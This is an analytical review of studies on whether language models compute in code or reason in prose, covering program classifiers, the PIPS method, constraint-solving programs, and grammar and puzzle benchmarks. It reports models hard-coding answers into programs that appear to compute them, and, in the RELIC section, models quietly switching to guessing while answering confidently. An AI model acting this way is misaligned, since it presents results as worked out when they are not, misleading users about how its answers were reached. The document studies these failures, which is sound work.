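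The classifier also missed about a third of the no-logic programs. It labeled 16 of GPT-4o-mini's programs disorganized, but when the researchers read them, they found that nine were primitive and five were no-logic. The classifier therefore probably underestimates the share of no-logic programs, at least on the problems the researchers used to test it.

### What changed on harder problems

The easier problems came from ASDiv, a collection of school word problems. The researchers kept only those that need skills such as solving a system of equations or finding a greatest common divisor. For harder ones, they used MATH500, a set of 500 problems from a collection that goes up to high-school competition level.

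All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Two are OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. The other three are fairly small models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and StarCoder2, a model for writing code, with 15 billion.

Ungrounded programs made up 43% of Llama 3.1's output on ASDiv, 29% of StarCoder2's, 26% of GPT-4's, 14% of GPT-4o-mini's and 7% of Qwen2.5's. Most of GPT-4's ungrounded programs used brute force, and these made up 20% of all its programs. StarCoder2 more often gave the answer outright, and 16% of its programs were in the no-logic class.

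In the July abstract, Al-Khalili and colleagues say that closed models ground their programs in mathematical concepts while open ones often resort to unsound reasoning. The April figures for ASDiv don't show such a clear split between closed and open models. Qwen2.5, an open model, had the fewest ungrounded programs, and GPT-4, a closed model, had nearly as many as StarCoder2, an open one. In the April text, they contrast older models with newer ones, which fits these figures somewhat better.

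Only GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 and StarCoder2 were also tested on MATH500. The researchers report that, for all three, conceptual programs fell to half their earlier level, while brute-force and no-logic programs doubled.

The April abstract makes the stronger claim that grounded programs as a whole fell by half while ungrounded ones doubled. Both can be true only if a third of the programs were ungrounded to begin with, since the two shares must add up to 100%. StarCoder2's starting share was close to a third, but the other two models' shares were not. If GPT-4o-mini's ungrounded share doubled from 14% to 28%, its grounded share fell only from 86% to 72%. Its conceptual programs could still have halved if primitive or from-scratch programs replaced some of them. By this calculation, most of the programs that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 wrote for competition problems still used some mathematics to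 compute the answer.

MATH500 is harder than ASDiv, but it also contains different kinds of problem. The researchers selected ASDiv problems about divisors and multiples, which a single library function can solve. The most common calls on ASDiv were `math.gcd`, `abs`, `math.lcm` and `min`, while the most common on MATH500 was `sympy.solve`, which solves equations. Conceptual programs may be less common on MATH500 partly because fewer of its problems have a ready-made function.

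The classifier is another source of doubt, because the researchers trained and tested it on labelled ASDiv programs, then used it on MATH500 without reporting its accuracy there. Programs for competition problems may differ in length and structure, so limits that work for ASDiv programs may not suit them. If the classifier missed fewer no-logic programs on MATH500 than on ASDiv, their number would appear to rise even if the models behaved the same way.

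The prompts also differed between the two datasets. On ASDiv, the models saw three examples from Gao and colleagues' prompt, all simple arithmetic problems, such as working out how many golf balls a man has left. The MATH500 examples were harder, and some used mathematical libraries. These examples should have encouraged conceptual programs, but StarCoder2 wrote hardly any on MATH500, so the examples are unlikely to explain its drop. The researchers removed the examples for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5, apparently only on MATH500, because they had noticed that the models wrote less in ordinary language without them.

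### Why programs with no logic can score well

Grounded programs were often no more accurate than the other kinds, contrary to what Al-Khalili and colleagues expected. The table shows how often each kind of program gave the right answer, except for the disorganized class, which the classifier identified poorly.

| Correct answers | Conceptual | Primitive | From-scratch | Brute force | No logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
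| **ASDiv** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.5% | 96.5% | 86.3% | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 86% | 100% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.5% | 78.3% | 89.4% | 100% | 100% |
| StarCoder2 | 48% | 44.4% | 76.4% | 47.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 35.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 53.7% | 57.5% |
| **MATH500** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.5% | 59.2% | 48.7% | 48.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 48.6% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 60.2% | 62.5% |
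| StarCoder2 | 10% | 17.1% | 0% | 25% | 46.1% |

On ASDiv, GPT-4 did much better with conceptual programs than with no-logic ones, but StarCoder2 and Llama 3.1 did worse. The researchers warn that the GPT models and Qwen2.5 wrote too few ungrounded programs on this dataset to support firm conclusions, so Qwen2.5's two perfect scores mean little. On MATH500, none of the three models did better with conceptual programs. GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same with both kinds, while StarCoder2 was more than four times as accurate when it just returned an answer.

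Each model chose what kind of program to write for each problem, so the columns cover different sets of problems. A model might return an answer directly when a problem is easy enough to solve at once, and call a library when it is not. The columns therefore don't show that StarCoder2 would have done better by giving up on code.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whichever kind of program it writes. If two-thirds of its direct answers but only one-third of its library programs are for easy problems, the direct answers will be right 60% of the time and the library programs 40%. That 20-point gap comes entirely from the difficulty of the problems.

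StarCoder2's results are hard to explain without something like this. A model that gets one competition problem in ten right with a library is unlikely to solve nearly half of equally hard ones without any working. The researchers' explanation is that the models memorized answers. That is possible, since the MATH problems had been public for years, but the researchers didn't test it. A reader can't tell from a constant in a program whether the model remembered the answer, worked it out at once or guessed. Giving the model the same problems with different numbers, as Gao and colleagues did with GSM8K, would help distinguish memory from calculation.

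The breakdown by subject is some evidence against the idea that the models gave direct answers to easier problems. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 used primitive programs more for easier subjects such as prealgebra, and relied on direct answers or brute force for intermediate algebra, number theory and some algebra. But the breakdown combines direct answers with brute force, and every subject contains both easy and hard problems. The MATH collection rates each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5, so researchers could compare the classes of program within each level. The April version does not include that comparison.

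Programs that compute something also have more ways to go wrong. The researchers read 20 conceptual programs by Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 to find out why they did so badly. In 18, the model had called a function for the wrong concept, and in the other two it had copied information from the question incorrectly. Similarly, some of Llama 3.1's from-scratch programs found the greatest common divisor when the problem required the least common multiple, or the reverse. These programs still count as grounded because they use mathematics, even though it is the wrong mathematics. The classes describe how a program works, not whether the model translated the problem correctly.

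Bugs add to the difference. On MATH500, StarCoder2 wrote 60 programs with bugs, Qwen2.5 wrote 40 and GPT-4o-mini wrote five. Many used undefined names, and some of StarCoder2's programs called functions that don't exist, such as `log3` in Python's math library. A program that contains only `return 36` cannot fail this way. The researchers discarded programs that Python could not parse, but an undefined name causes an error only when the program runs, so most of these programs probably stayed in the analysis and counted as wrong answers.

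Comparing the classes fairly would mean asking a model to solve the same problem several times, once with each kind of program.

### GPT-4o-mini's comments

Because the no-logic class had grown on MATH500, Al-Khalili and colleagues read some of its programs. Many of those by StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 simply returned an answer. They write that for GPT-4o-mini, "many instances solve the questions with comments in natural language". They don't say how many programs they read or how many had solutions in comments.

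The classifier couldn't count programs with solutions in comments, because Python leaves comments out of the syntax tree. It treats a page of commented reasoning followed by `return 36` the same as `return 36` alone. The ASDiv figures suggest a rough upper limit. If GPT-4o-mini's ungrounded programs doubled from 14% to about 28%, solutions in comments were only part of that 28%, which also includes brute force and direct answers. Misclassified programs could raise or lower the limit.

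The paper also doesn't report how often GPT-4o-mini solved the easier ASDiv problems in comments. The no-logic class was larger on MATH500 than on ASDiv, and some of its MATH500 programs contained solutions in comments, but this doesn't show that such solutions became more common. Some no-logic programs on ASDiv may also have contained them, but the researchers didn't check.

Al-Khalili and colleagues suggest that the preference for prose "might be due to problem complexity" and cite the study of GPT Code Interpreter by Chen and colleagues. In that study, however, GPT-4o used code more as multiplications got longer. The models there could also usually decide whether to write a program, whereas Al-Khalili and colleagues always asked for one, so a model that preferred to reason in prose had to do so inside the program.

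The lack of worked examples could also explain the comments. On MATH500, GPT-4o-mini had only an instruction, as in the case that *Program of Thoughts Prompting* reported. But the researchers chose this prompt because it produced less ordinary language than the one with examples, so examples may not have helped here. Qwen2.5 also had no examples, but when it skipped the computation, it mostly returned answers without explanation. A model's training probably affects whether it writes comments or returns only an answer.

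Some competition problems may be easier to explain than to program. A proof that only one value is possible may take two sentences, leaving the program nothing to compute. To test whether difficulty itself leads models to reason in comments, researchers could take one kind of problem, make it gradually larger while keeping the prompt the same, and count how many solutions are worked out in comments at each size.

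They would now need harder problems than those in MATH500. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Current reasoning models also need comments less, because they can work out a solution in their reasoning trace first, as the models Amonkar and colleagues tested usually did.

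## Programs that contain the answer instead of computing it

The no-logic programs in the previous section came from mathematics problems. In *Once Upon an Input*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Stein, Velingker and colleagues looked for the same fault in a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles, sorting words and questions about pictures. They call such programs trivial, and they introduce PIPS (per-instance program synthesis), a method that checks for trivial programs and has the model rewrite them.

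### How many programs were trivial

Stein and colleagues define trivial programs as those that "have an explicit return value hard-coded". Both `bare` and `by_comment` from the first section fit this definition. One of the paper's examples answers the question of how many large things in a picture of coloured shapes are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown ball. The program first sets two counters to zero. The model then describes the picture in comments, where it does all the counting, and sets the counters to 2 and 1. The program outputs 3, evidently their sum, but the correct answer is 1.

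The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, all of which newer models have since replaced, on 30 tasks. Twenty-three came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, four were sets of competition mathematics problems, and three were about pictures and family relationships. For comparison with PIPS, they asked each model for a program without showing it any examples, following the Program of Thoughts method.

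Some of the tasks, such as recommending a film, don't suit a program. To identify these tasks, a language model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, such as whether it required exact computation. A problem with at least eight yes answers counted as algorithmic, meaning that a non-trivial program could solve it. In 17 of the 30 tasks, most problems counted as algorithmic.

The paper reports that over 50% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's programs on these algorithmic tasks were trivial. In a post on the Hugging Face page for *Once Upon an Input*, Adam Stein, the lead author, gives the same figure for all 30 tasks. Both statements are consistent with the results for each task, which average about 54% for the 17 algorithmic tasks and 70% for all 30. On the algorithmic tasks, the averages are about 41% for GPT-4.1-mini and 46% for o4-mini. These averages may be slightly too high, because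 the paper describes the remaining programs as "well-formed" as well as non-trivial, so some programs may have been excluded for a different fault.

### How PIPS works

Before trying to solve a problem, PIPS decides whether to use code. The model estimates ten probabilities, including the chance that simple code can express the solution, that the first attempt will run, and that code will be more reliable than prose. A logistic classifier then makes the decision by converting a weighted sum of these estimates into a single probability. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the problems, for which they knew which approach had worked. If the classifier selects prose, the model answers with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and writes no program.

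If the classifier favours code, the model extracts the relevant facts from the question and writes them as structured data, which the paper calls symbols. For the question about shapes, the symbols are a list of five objects, each with a colour, material, shape, size and position. The model then writes a function that takes this list as input. In the paper's notation, the answer is *y* = *P*(*c*(*x*)), where *x* is the question, *c* extracts the symbols and *P* is the program.

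The instructions for this step say that the code "should not just return the answer or perform all reasoning in comments". For the shapes, the final program did roughly this:

```python
def solve(symbols):
    things = symbols["objects"]
    cyan = next(t["x"] for t in things if t["color"] == "cyan")
    brown = next(t["x"] for t in things if t["color"] == "brown")
    count = 0
    for t in things:
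        if t["size"] == "large" and brown < t["x"] < cyan:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

It returns 1, the correct answer.

Next, an interpreter runs the program, and a model judge reads the question's symbols, the code and the result. The judge checks for eight kinds of problem. To catch trivial programs, it checks whether the code uses the symbols to compute the answer. It also looks for bugs, incorrect symbols, answers in the wrong format and results that look implausible, among other problems. The paper calls this feedback structural, but a language model provides most of it, whereas the classifier in the previous section counted operations in the syntax tree.

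The judge's instructions also allow a program to be written for one specific problem. A fixed series of "if" statements is acceptable as long as it uses the symbols. The partly hard-coded program `return limit - 500 - 200 + 100` might therefore pass because it uses the limit, although it gives the wrong count for a limit of 1200.

If the judge finds a problem, the model receives the criticism, the program's output and any error message. It can then rewrite the program, correct the symbols or do both. PIPS repeats this up to 30 times and uses the last program if none passes. The revision prompt also lets the model reply "FINISHED" if it finds no errors.

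### Accuracy with and without PIPS

Stein and colleagues average accuracy across tasks with the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. The harmonic mean of 80% and 2% is about 4%. If the lower score rises to 10%, the harmonic mean rises to about 18%, while the ordinary average only rises from 41% to 45%.

| Harmonic mean accuracy | Prose | Program of Thoughts | PIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
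| **All 30 tasks** | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.7% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 21.1% | 29.7% | 30.5% |
| o4-mini | 30.4% | 34.0% | 39.7% |
| **17 algorithmic tasks** | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.9% | 9.4% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.7% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 38.9% | 54.8% |

The gains reported in the abstract, 8.6 percentage points over Program of Thoughts and 9.4 over prose, are for Gemini. GPT-4.1-mini gained only 0.8 points over Program of Thoughts. With an ordinary average, Gemini's gains shrink to about 5 points over Program of Thoughts and 3 over prose, because much of the improvement came from tasks where it had scored close to zero. On Temporal Sequence, for example, its score rose from 0.6% to 9.4%.

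PIPS also cost more. With Gemini, it was three to four times as expensive as either alternative because it used about ten times as many input tokens and twice as many output tokens.

Stein and colleagues report that PIPS reduced undesirable programs on algorithmic tasks by 65.1% for Gemini. An undesirable program is one that hard-codes its answer, returns the wrong type of value, contains a syntax error or leaves a placeholder where code should be. The table shows how much PIPS reduced each fault, and how much accuracy improved on the BIG-Bench Extra Hard problems where PIPS fixed that fault.

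| Fault | Fall in frequency | Programs fixed | Accuracy gain on those problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answer | up to 75.6% | 1,138 | 5.2 points |
| Wrong type of value | 49.2% | 297 | 16.8 points |
| Syntax error | 86.8% | 200 | 20.0 points |
| Placeholder | 36.3% | 194 | 7.2 points |

Replacing hard-coded answers helped least per program. A program with a syntax error never gives an answer, so a working replacement can only help, but a hard-coded answer is already right whenever the model's reasoning was right. The 5.2-point gain amounts to about 59 extra correct answers from 1,138 new programs. However, someone can inspect how the new programs reach their answers.

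There are two reasons to be cautious about the 65.1% figure. First, Stein and colleagues judged the programs by the same criteria PIPS uses to reject them, so a large fall is partly built into the method. Second, the PIPS paper doesn't report a human check of the judge, which would help because Al-Khalili and colleagues' model judge missed many no-logic programs.

PIPS can also avoid a trivial program by not writing a program at all. On the second set of competition problems, the share for which Gemini wrote non-trivial programs fell from 46.9% to zero with PIPS, because the classifier sent every problem to prose. Across the algorithmic tasks, its average share of problems with non-trivial code rose only from about 46% to 63%. This is much less than the fall in trivial programs would suggest, so PIPS probably replaced many of them with prose answers rather than better code.

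### Which parts of PIPS helped

The full method had a harmonic mean score of 20.8% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The score fell to 18.3% without the choice between code and prose, to 12.9% without the judge and the revisions as well, and to 4.3% when the model also wrote its program without extracting symbols first.

Extracting the symbols therefore seems to have mattered most, with a difference of 8.6 points. But the text gives this gain as 4 points, and the gain from choosing between code and prose as 2.2 points instead of 2.5. An appendix also gives a different score, 17.1%, for what appears to be the full method on the same tasks. The order of importance may be right, but the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

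Across all 30 tasks, PIPS without any revisions was 5.6 points better than Program of Thoughts, so the judge and the revisions account for only about 3 of the 8.6 points in the headline result. Retrying until a program ran without an error raised Program of Thoughts only from 9.5% to 9.8% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Such a small gain would be expected if trivial programs were the main fault, because a program like `return 400` runs without an error the first time.

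The choice between code and prose could change the result on only 24.8% of the problems, where one approach was right and the other wrong. Gemini's classifier picked the right approach on 65.3% of these. Always requiring code lowered accuracy on the 13 non-algorithmic tasks, where Gemini scored 19.9% in prose and 15.1% when PIPS had to write a program every time.

### Trivial programs and difficulty

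Stein and colleagues don't report whether trivial programs become more common as problems get harder, but their results for the four sets of competition problems give some indication. The problems come from *Omni-MATH* (2024), which rates problems on a ten-point difficulty scale and groups them into four tiers, 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and 7–10. The PIPS study numbers its sets from 1 to 4, and these probably correspond to the tiers, although Stein and colleagues don't say so.

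| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-trivial programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.5% | 46.9% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| Non-trivial programs, GPT-4.1-mini | 76.2% | 63.1% | 35.6% | 28.7% |
| Non-trivial programs, o4-mini | 78.1% | 56.9% | 36.9% | 31.2% |
| Problems classed as algorithmic | 99.5% | 83.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% |

These figures are for programs written without PIPS. All three models wrote non-trivial programs much less often in sets 3 and 4 than in set 1. This seems to support the idea that models stop computing in code when problems get hard.

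However, the share of algorithmic problems, meaning those a program could solve, fell too, and more steeply than the share of non-trivial programs by GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. For every 100 algorithmic problems, GPT-4.1-mini wrote about 77 non-trivial programs in set 1 and about 94 in set 4. For o4-mini, the ratio rose from 78 to 102. (It can exceed 100 because a model can write a non-trivial program for a problem that the researchers' classifier considered unsuitable.) Only Gemini's ratio fell, and only slightly, from 58 to 53. The rise in trivial programs could therefore come from the kind of problem rather than its difficulty.

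The sets also don't get steadily harder for these models. All three did better in prose on set 4 than on set 3, and o4-mini's score rose from 55.6% to 66.2%.

The other tasks also suggest that the kind of problem matters more than its difficulty. Buggy Tables was one of Gemini's hardest tasks, with 1.9% right in prose, yet 99.4% of its programs were non-trivial. On Causal Understanding, Gemini got 53.7% right in prose, but only 1.2% of its programs were non-trivial.

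### Scheduling problems

Scheduling and routing problems offer a better test of difficulty because researchers can count the constraints in each one. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared programs with direct answers on four tasks, using 100 problems for each: finding a time for a meeting, planning a trip between cities, arranging to meet friends around San Francisco and solving logic grid puzzles. Each problem requires choosing values, such as a start time, that satisfy every constraint.

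The experiments covered four reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5, and two models without long reasoning traces, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Each model answered directly, wrote an ordinary Python program, and wrote a program for Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. Suppose a one-hour meeting must fall between 9:00 and 17:00, and 9:00 to 10:00 is taken. A Z3 program only has to state that the meeting starts between 10:00 and 16:00, and the solver finds a time. A Python program also needs code to search for a time. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

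Models usually did better when they answered directly than when they wrote programs. According to the abstract, programs did worse in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task, though the counts in the main text add up to 16. Programs were consistently worse for trip planning, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 did better with them when arranging to meet friends. Python programs did better than Z3 programs in 15 of the 24 combinations, even though Z3 does the searching itself. The researchers note that models are trained on far more ordinary Python than Z3 code.

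### What happened as constraints increased

In theory, programs should work better for larger problems. Ten decisions with eight options each give 8¹⁰ possible answers, or just over a billion. Someone solving the problem directly may have to search many of these, but a program only needs to describe the decisions, their options and the constraints.

Accuracy was much lower on the fifth of problems with the most constraints than on the fifth with the fewest, both for direct answers and for programs, on every task except finding a meeting time, which was the easiest. For Python programs, even with revisions, accuracy on the more constrained problems was less than half as high in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

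Part of the explanation may be that a model has to translate every constraint correctly, and longer problems give it more chances to make a mistake. If it translated each constraint correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of them right in 74% of problems with ten constraints but only 40% of problems with 30.

The errors fit this explanation. The researchers read 80 failed programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5 that ran but returned a wrong plan or none. Most defined a constraint incorrectly, including 95% of Qwen3's. One treated 2:16 as an end time when it was a start time, and another used 9:16 instead of 9:18. Revisions fixed most crashes but could not fix these mistakes when the program still found a plan, because the solver returned no error.

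### Hard-coded itineraries

Amonkar and colleagues also read 160 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote before producing their programs. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and fewer than three-quarters of Qwen3's, were mainly about the code. In many of the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself, then wrote a program that searched for the answer. In some, it wrote its own answer into the program, without any constraints or search. The paper charts how common each kind was but doesn't state the share that hard-coded the answer.

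One of its examples is a program by o3-mini for a 16-day trip to Bucharest, Lyon and Porto. The traveller wants seven days in Bucharest, seven in Lyon and four in Porto, and a day spent flying counts towards both cities. A wedding in Bucharest fixes the first week. In shortened form, the program looks like this:

```python
def plan():
    total, bucharest, lyon, porto = 16, 7, 7, 4
    # Fly to Lyon on day 7. Seven days there end on day 13.
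    # Days 13 to 16 leave four days for Porto.
    return [("1-7", "Bucharest"),
            ("7-13", "Lyon"),
            ("13-16", "Porto")]
```

The itinerary is correct, and the comments explain it well. But the program never uses the four numbers in its first line. Computing the second flight would have taken only one more line, `leave_lyon = bucharest + lyon - 1`, which gives 13. The problem has only three cities, so hard-coding can occur even when a problem is small enough to program.

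The researchers suggest that reasoning models try to solve the problem because their training rewards finding solutions rather than describing problems formally. They also blame this tendency for the programs' poor results, but their 2026 follow-up, the study of reasoning traces described in the first section, doesn't support that claim. Amonkar and colleagues compared different attempts at the same problem and found that attempts devoting ten percentage points more of the trace to solving differed in accuracy by only 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

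In the follow-up, models did more solving in prose on larger problems, but only on two of the four tasks. From the smallest third of problems to the largest, the average length of this solving rose from 3,873 to 10,971 tokens on arranging to meet friends, and from 532 to 4,148 on logic grid puzzles. It didn't rise on finding meeting times or stacking blocks. Models also did more solving in prose when they had to write Python than when they wrote for a solver, perhaps because in Python they had to design the search themselves.

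When models did more of the solving in the trace, they usually still didn't write a hard-coded program. Hard-coded programs were far rarer than they were for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the earlier study, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because the later one used newer reasoning models, different tasks and a prompt instructing the models to leave the solving to the program.

### Programs that compute the wrong thing

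A check for trivial programs can show that a program uses its input, but not that it uses it correctly. On Dyck Languages, a task about matching brackets, PIPS raised Gemini's share of non-trivial programs from 1.9% to 90.0%, but Gemini's accuracy fell from 8.1% to 5.0%. GPT-4.1-mini's share rose similarly, from 6.9% to 95.0%, and its accuracy also rose, from 17.5% to 50.6%. A reader who saw only the shares of non-trivial programs could not tell which model had become more accurate.

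Even a correct answer can come from the wrong computation. The PIPS program for the coloured shapes compares the objects' `x` positions, which normally run from left to right, although the question is about what is in front and behind. It counts one yellow cube and gives 1. Comparing the `y` positions, which are also in the symbols, would give 1 too, but by counting a green cube.

In another of the paper's examples, the program follows the question less closely. The question asks for the colour of a small shiny object behind a big ball. The ball is to the right of a big metallic thing, which is behind a big brown cube. The extracted symbols contain only one position for each object, so the program can't distinguish "behind" from "to the right of". It looks for the metallic thing to the right of the cube and then picks the nearest big ball, which is on the wrong side. A comment describes the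 small object as gold, but the program returns "brown", the correct answer, and Stein and colleagues present it as a success.

The PIPS judge checks for bugs and mistakes in the symbols, so it could in principle have caught these errors. But to do so it would have to translate the question correctly, which is the step the first model got wrong.

In their 2026 study of reasoning traces, Amonkar and colleagues found that a program can repeat the model's mistake even when it computes the answer afresh. In 84 cases, the model reached a wrong answer in its trace and then wrote an independent program. Only 32% of these programs gave a correct answer, and 37 of the 84 gave the same wrong answer as the trace. Amonkar and colleagues note that their judge may have missed some subtle copying. If it did not, the model most likely misread the problem and used the same misreading in both the trace and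 the program, so even a correct search would give the wrong answer.

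## Prose reasoning on problems that grow longer

A model that doesn't run a program has to carry out every step of its method in text. Two groups of researchers tested models on problems of increasing size, one using artificial grammars and the other using puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Both found that models wrote more as the problems grew, up to a point, and then wrote less. The group that used grammars also checked whether the models were still using a valid method.

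### Deciding whether a grammar can produce a string

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a grammar and a string of symbols and asks whether the grammar can produce the string. A grammar in this sense is a list of rules for replacing symbols. This one has five:

```
S -> A B
A -> C A
A -> 'y'
B -> 'z'
C -> 'x'
```

Every string starts as S. Each rule replaces the symbol on its left with the symbols on its right, and rules are applied until only lower-case letters remain. To produce `x x y z`, S becomes A B, and B becomes z. A becomes C A, and C becomes the first x. The remaining A becomes C A again, this C becomes the second x, and the last A becomes y.

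The same grammar cannot produce `x y x z`. The final z would have to come from B, so A would have to produce `x y x`, but everything A can produce ends in y.

The grammars in RELIC can have hundreds of rules, such as `NT180 -> NT47 NT121`, and the strings have up to 50 symbols. Several rules may apply at each point, and a string can split into two parts in many places. Standard algorithms take time proportional to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. Petty and colleagues calculate that when a model reasons in prose, doubling the length more than triples the number of steps, even by their lowest estimate.

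The 200 grammars were generated at random, so the models had almost certainly never seen them. The strings that a grammar couldn't produce were random sequences of its symbols, which are easier to reject than strings with a single small error.

### Scores on RELIC

The researchers tested eight models, including five from OpenAI that they ran in April and May 2025. The models could reason in any way but had to end with "Yes" or "No". The scores give equal weight to strings the grammar can produce and strings it can't, so guessing would score 50%.

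| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% |

These averages combine good results on small problems with near-random results on large ones. Some models were highly accurate on small grammars, but all were at or below chance as the number of rules for splitting a symbol in two approached 500. Accuracy also dropped quickly as strings got longer, most steeply somewhere between five and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

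GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini answered "Yes" to almost every string of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 answered "No" to most strings of any length. The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, and the researchers' limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut off some of its answers and made its score too low.

### From working through the rules to guessing

OpenAI hides the reasoning traces of o3 and o4-mini, but Petty and colleagues could read the reasoning of the other six models. Some of these models' solutions to small problems were sound. When GPT-4.1-mini had to decide whether a grammar could produce a string of five symbols, it listed the four places where the string could split, tried them, and found a complete derivation.

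On larger problems, a model might describe a valid method and then abandon it. In one trace, the DeepSeek model correctly proposes to break the string down using the grammar's rules. It then turns to the string's length, which is irrelevant, and counts 41 symbols, although the string it copied out has 46. Next, it finds a rule that produces the first symbol and infers from another that the second should be `t1`. Because the second symbol is `t104`, the model rejects the string without ruling out other ways to produce it, although the grammar can produce it.

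A bad method can also give the right answer. In another trace, the same model treats the task as checking whether the string contains `t27`, a symbol that isn't in the grammar. It searches the string, doesn't find `t27` and correctly answers "No".

The researchers had GPT-5 classify answers from the three GPT-4.1 models to measure how often the models changed their method. GPT-5 classified an answer as rule-based only if the model wrote out a full derivation or rigorously showed that none existed. An answer was heuristic if it relied on guesswork, such as arguing that a long string is probably valid. GPT-5's instructions also included a category for answers containing a written-out program, but the results compare only rule-based and heuristic answers.

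For all three models, the share of rule-based answers peaked at short strings and then fell quickly as the models switched to guessing. Petty and colleagues show this in a chart but don't give percentages. They classified 62 answers themselves, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 83%. Some of GPT-5's errors could affect the size of the shift, but they would have to vary a lot with string length to create it. The share of rule-based answers may also overstate how much sound reasoning there was, because nobody checked every step of the derivations for mistakes.

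The models wrote more as the strings got longer, but the number of tokens soon peaked, at roughly a tenth of what the models could have used, and then declined. On the chart, the peak appears to be at four symbols for GPT-4.1-nano, eight for GPT-4.1 and 12 for o3. Continuing to follow the rules would have taken far more tokens for strings of 50 symbols. For the GPT-4.1 models, the number of tokens began to fall at about the same string length as the share of rule-based answers.

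The token counts for o3 and o4-mini followed the same pattern, so Petty and colleagues conclude that these models also started to guess. They call this "quiet quitting" because a user sees only a confident "Yes" or "No". The conclusion is plausible but less certain than for the GPT-4.1 models. A short trace can contain a valid proof, since some long strings are easy to reject. With the five rules above, for instance, any string that doesn't end in z is impossible, however long it is. But if o3 had been finding such proofs, its accuracy on long strings should not have dropped to near chance.

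The earlier experiments mostly tested whether a model used code or prose. The GPT-4.1 models in RELIC changed their method while still writing prose, so knowing that a model "reasoned in text" isn't enough to tell whether it carried out an algorithm or fluently described one and then guessed. The study doesn't establish why the models changed their method. They may have been unable to keep track of so many rules, or their training may have discouraged very long answers.

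### Puzzles of adjustable size

A year before RELIC appeared in a journal, researchers at Apple reported a similar fall in the length of reasoning traces. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a disk can never go on top of a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

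The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river without breaking the rules about who can be left together. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, usually with 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

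On the smallest puzzles, models without a reasoning trace did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on the largest ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models' traces became shorter, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The shortening was strongest for o3-mini and weaker for Claude.

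Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with the checkers puzzle, which models are less likely to have memorized. A model can therefore fail to carry out a method in prose even when the prompt contains it.

Unlike the study by Petty and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking* does not classify the models' strategies, and a collapse in accuracy doesn't have to come from a change in strategy. Small errors can also add up over a long solution, as Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) point out in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*.

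According to a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks in 18.2% of its attempts. A model that followed the right method throughout but made errors on 0.67% of its moves would get the same score. It would solve about 43% of attempts with seven disks and 3% with nine, and this drop would look like a collapse.

Two findings don't fit this explanation well. A steady rate of slips wouldn't make the traces shorter, and it would tend to produce the first error at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first error before the 50th move with 12. This suggests that it wasn't applying one method consistently, though it doesn't show what it did instead.

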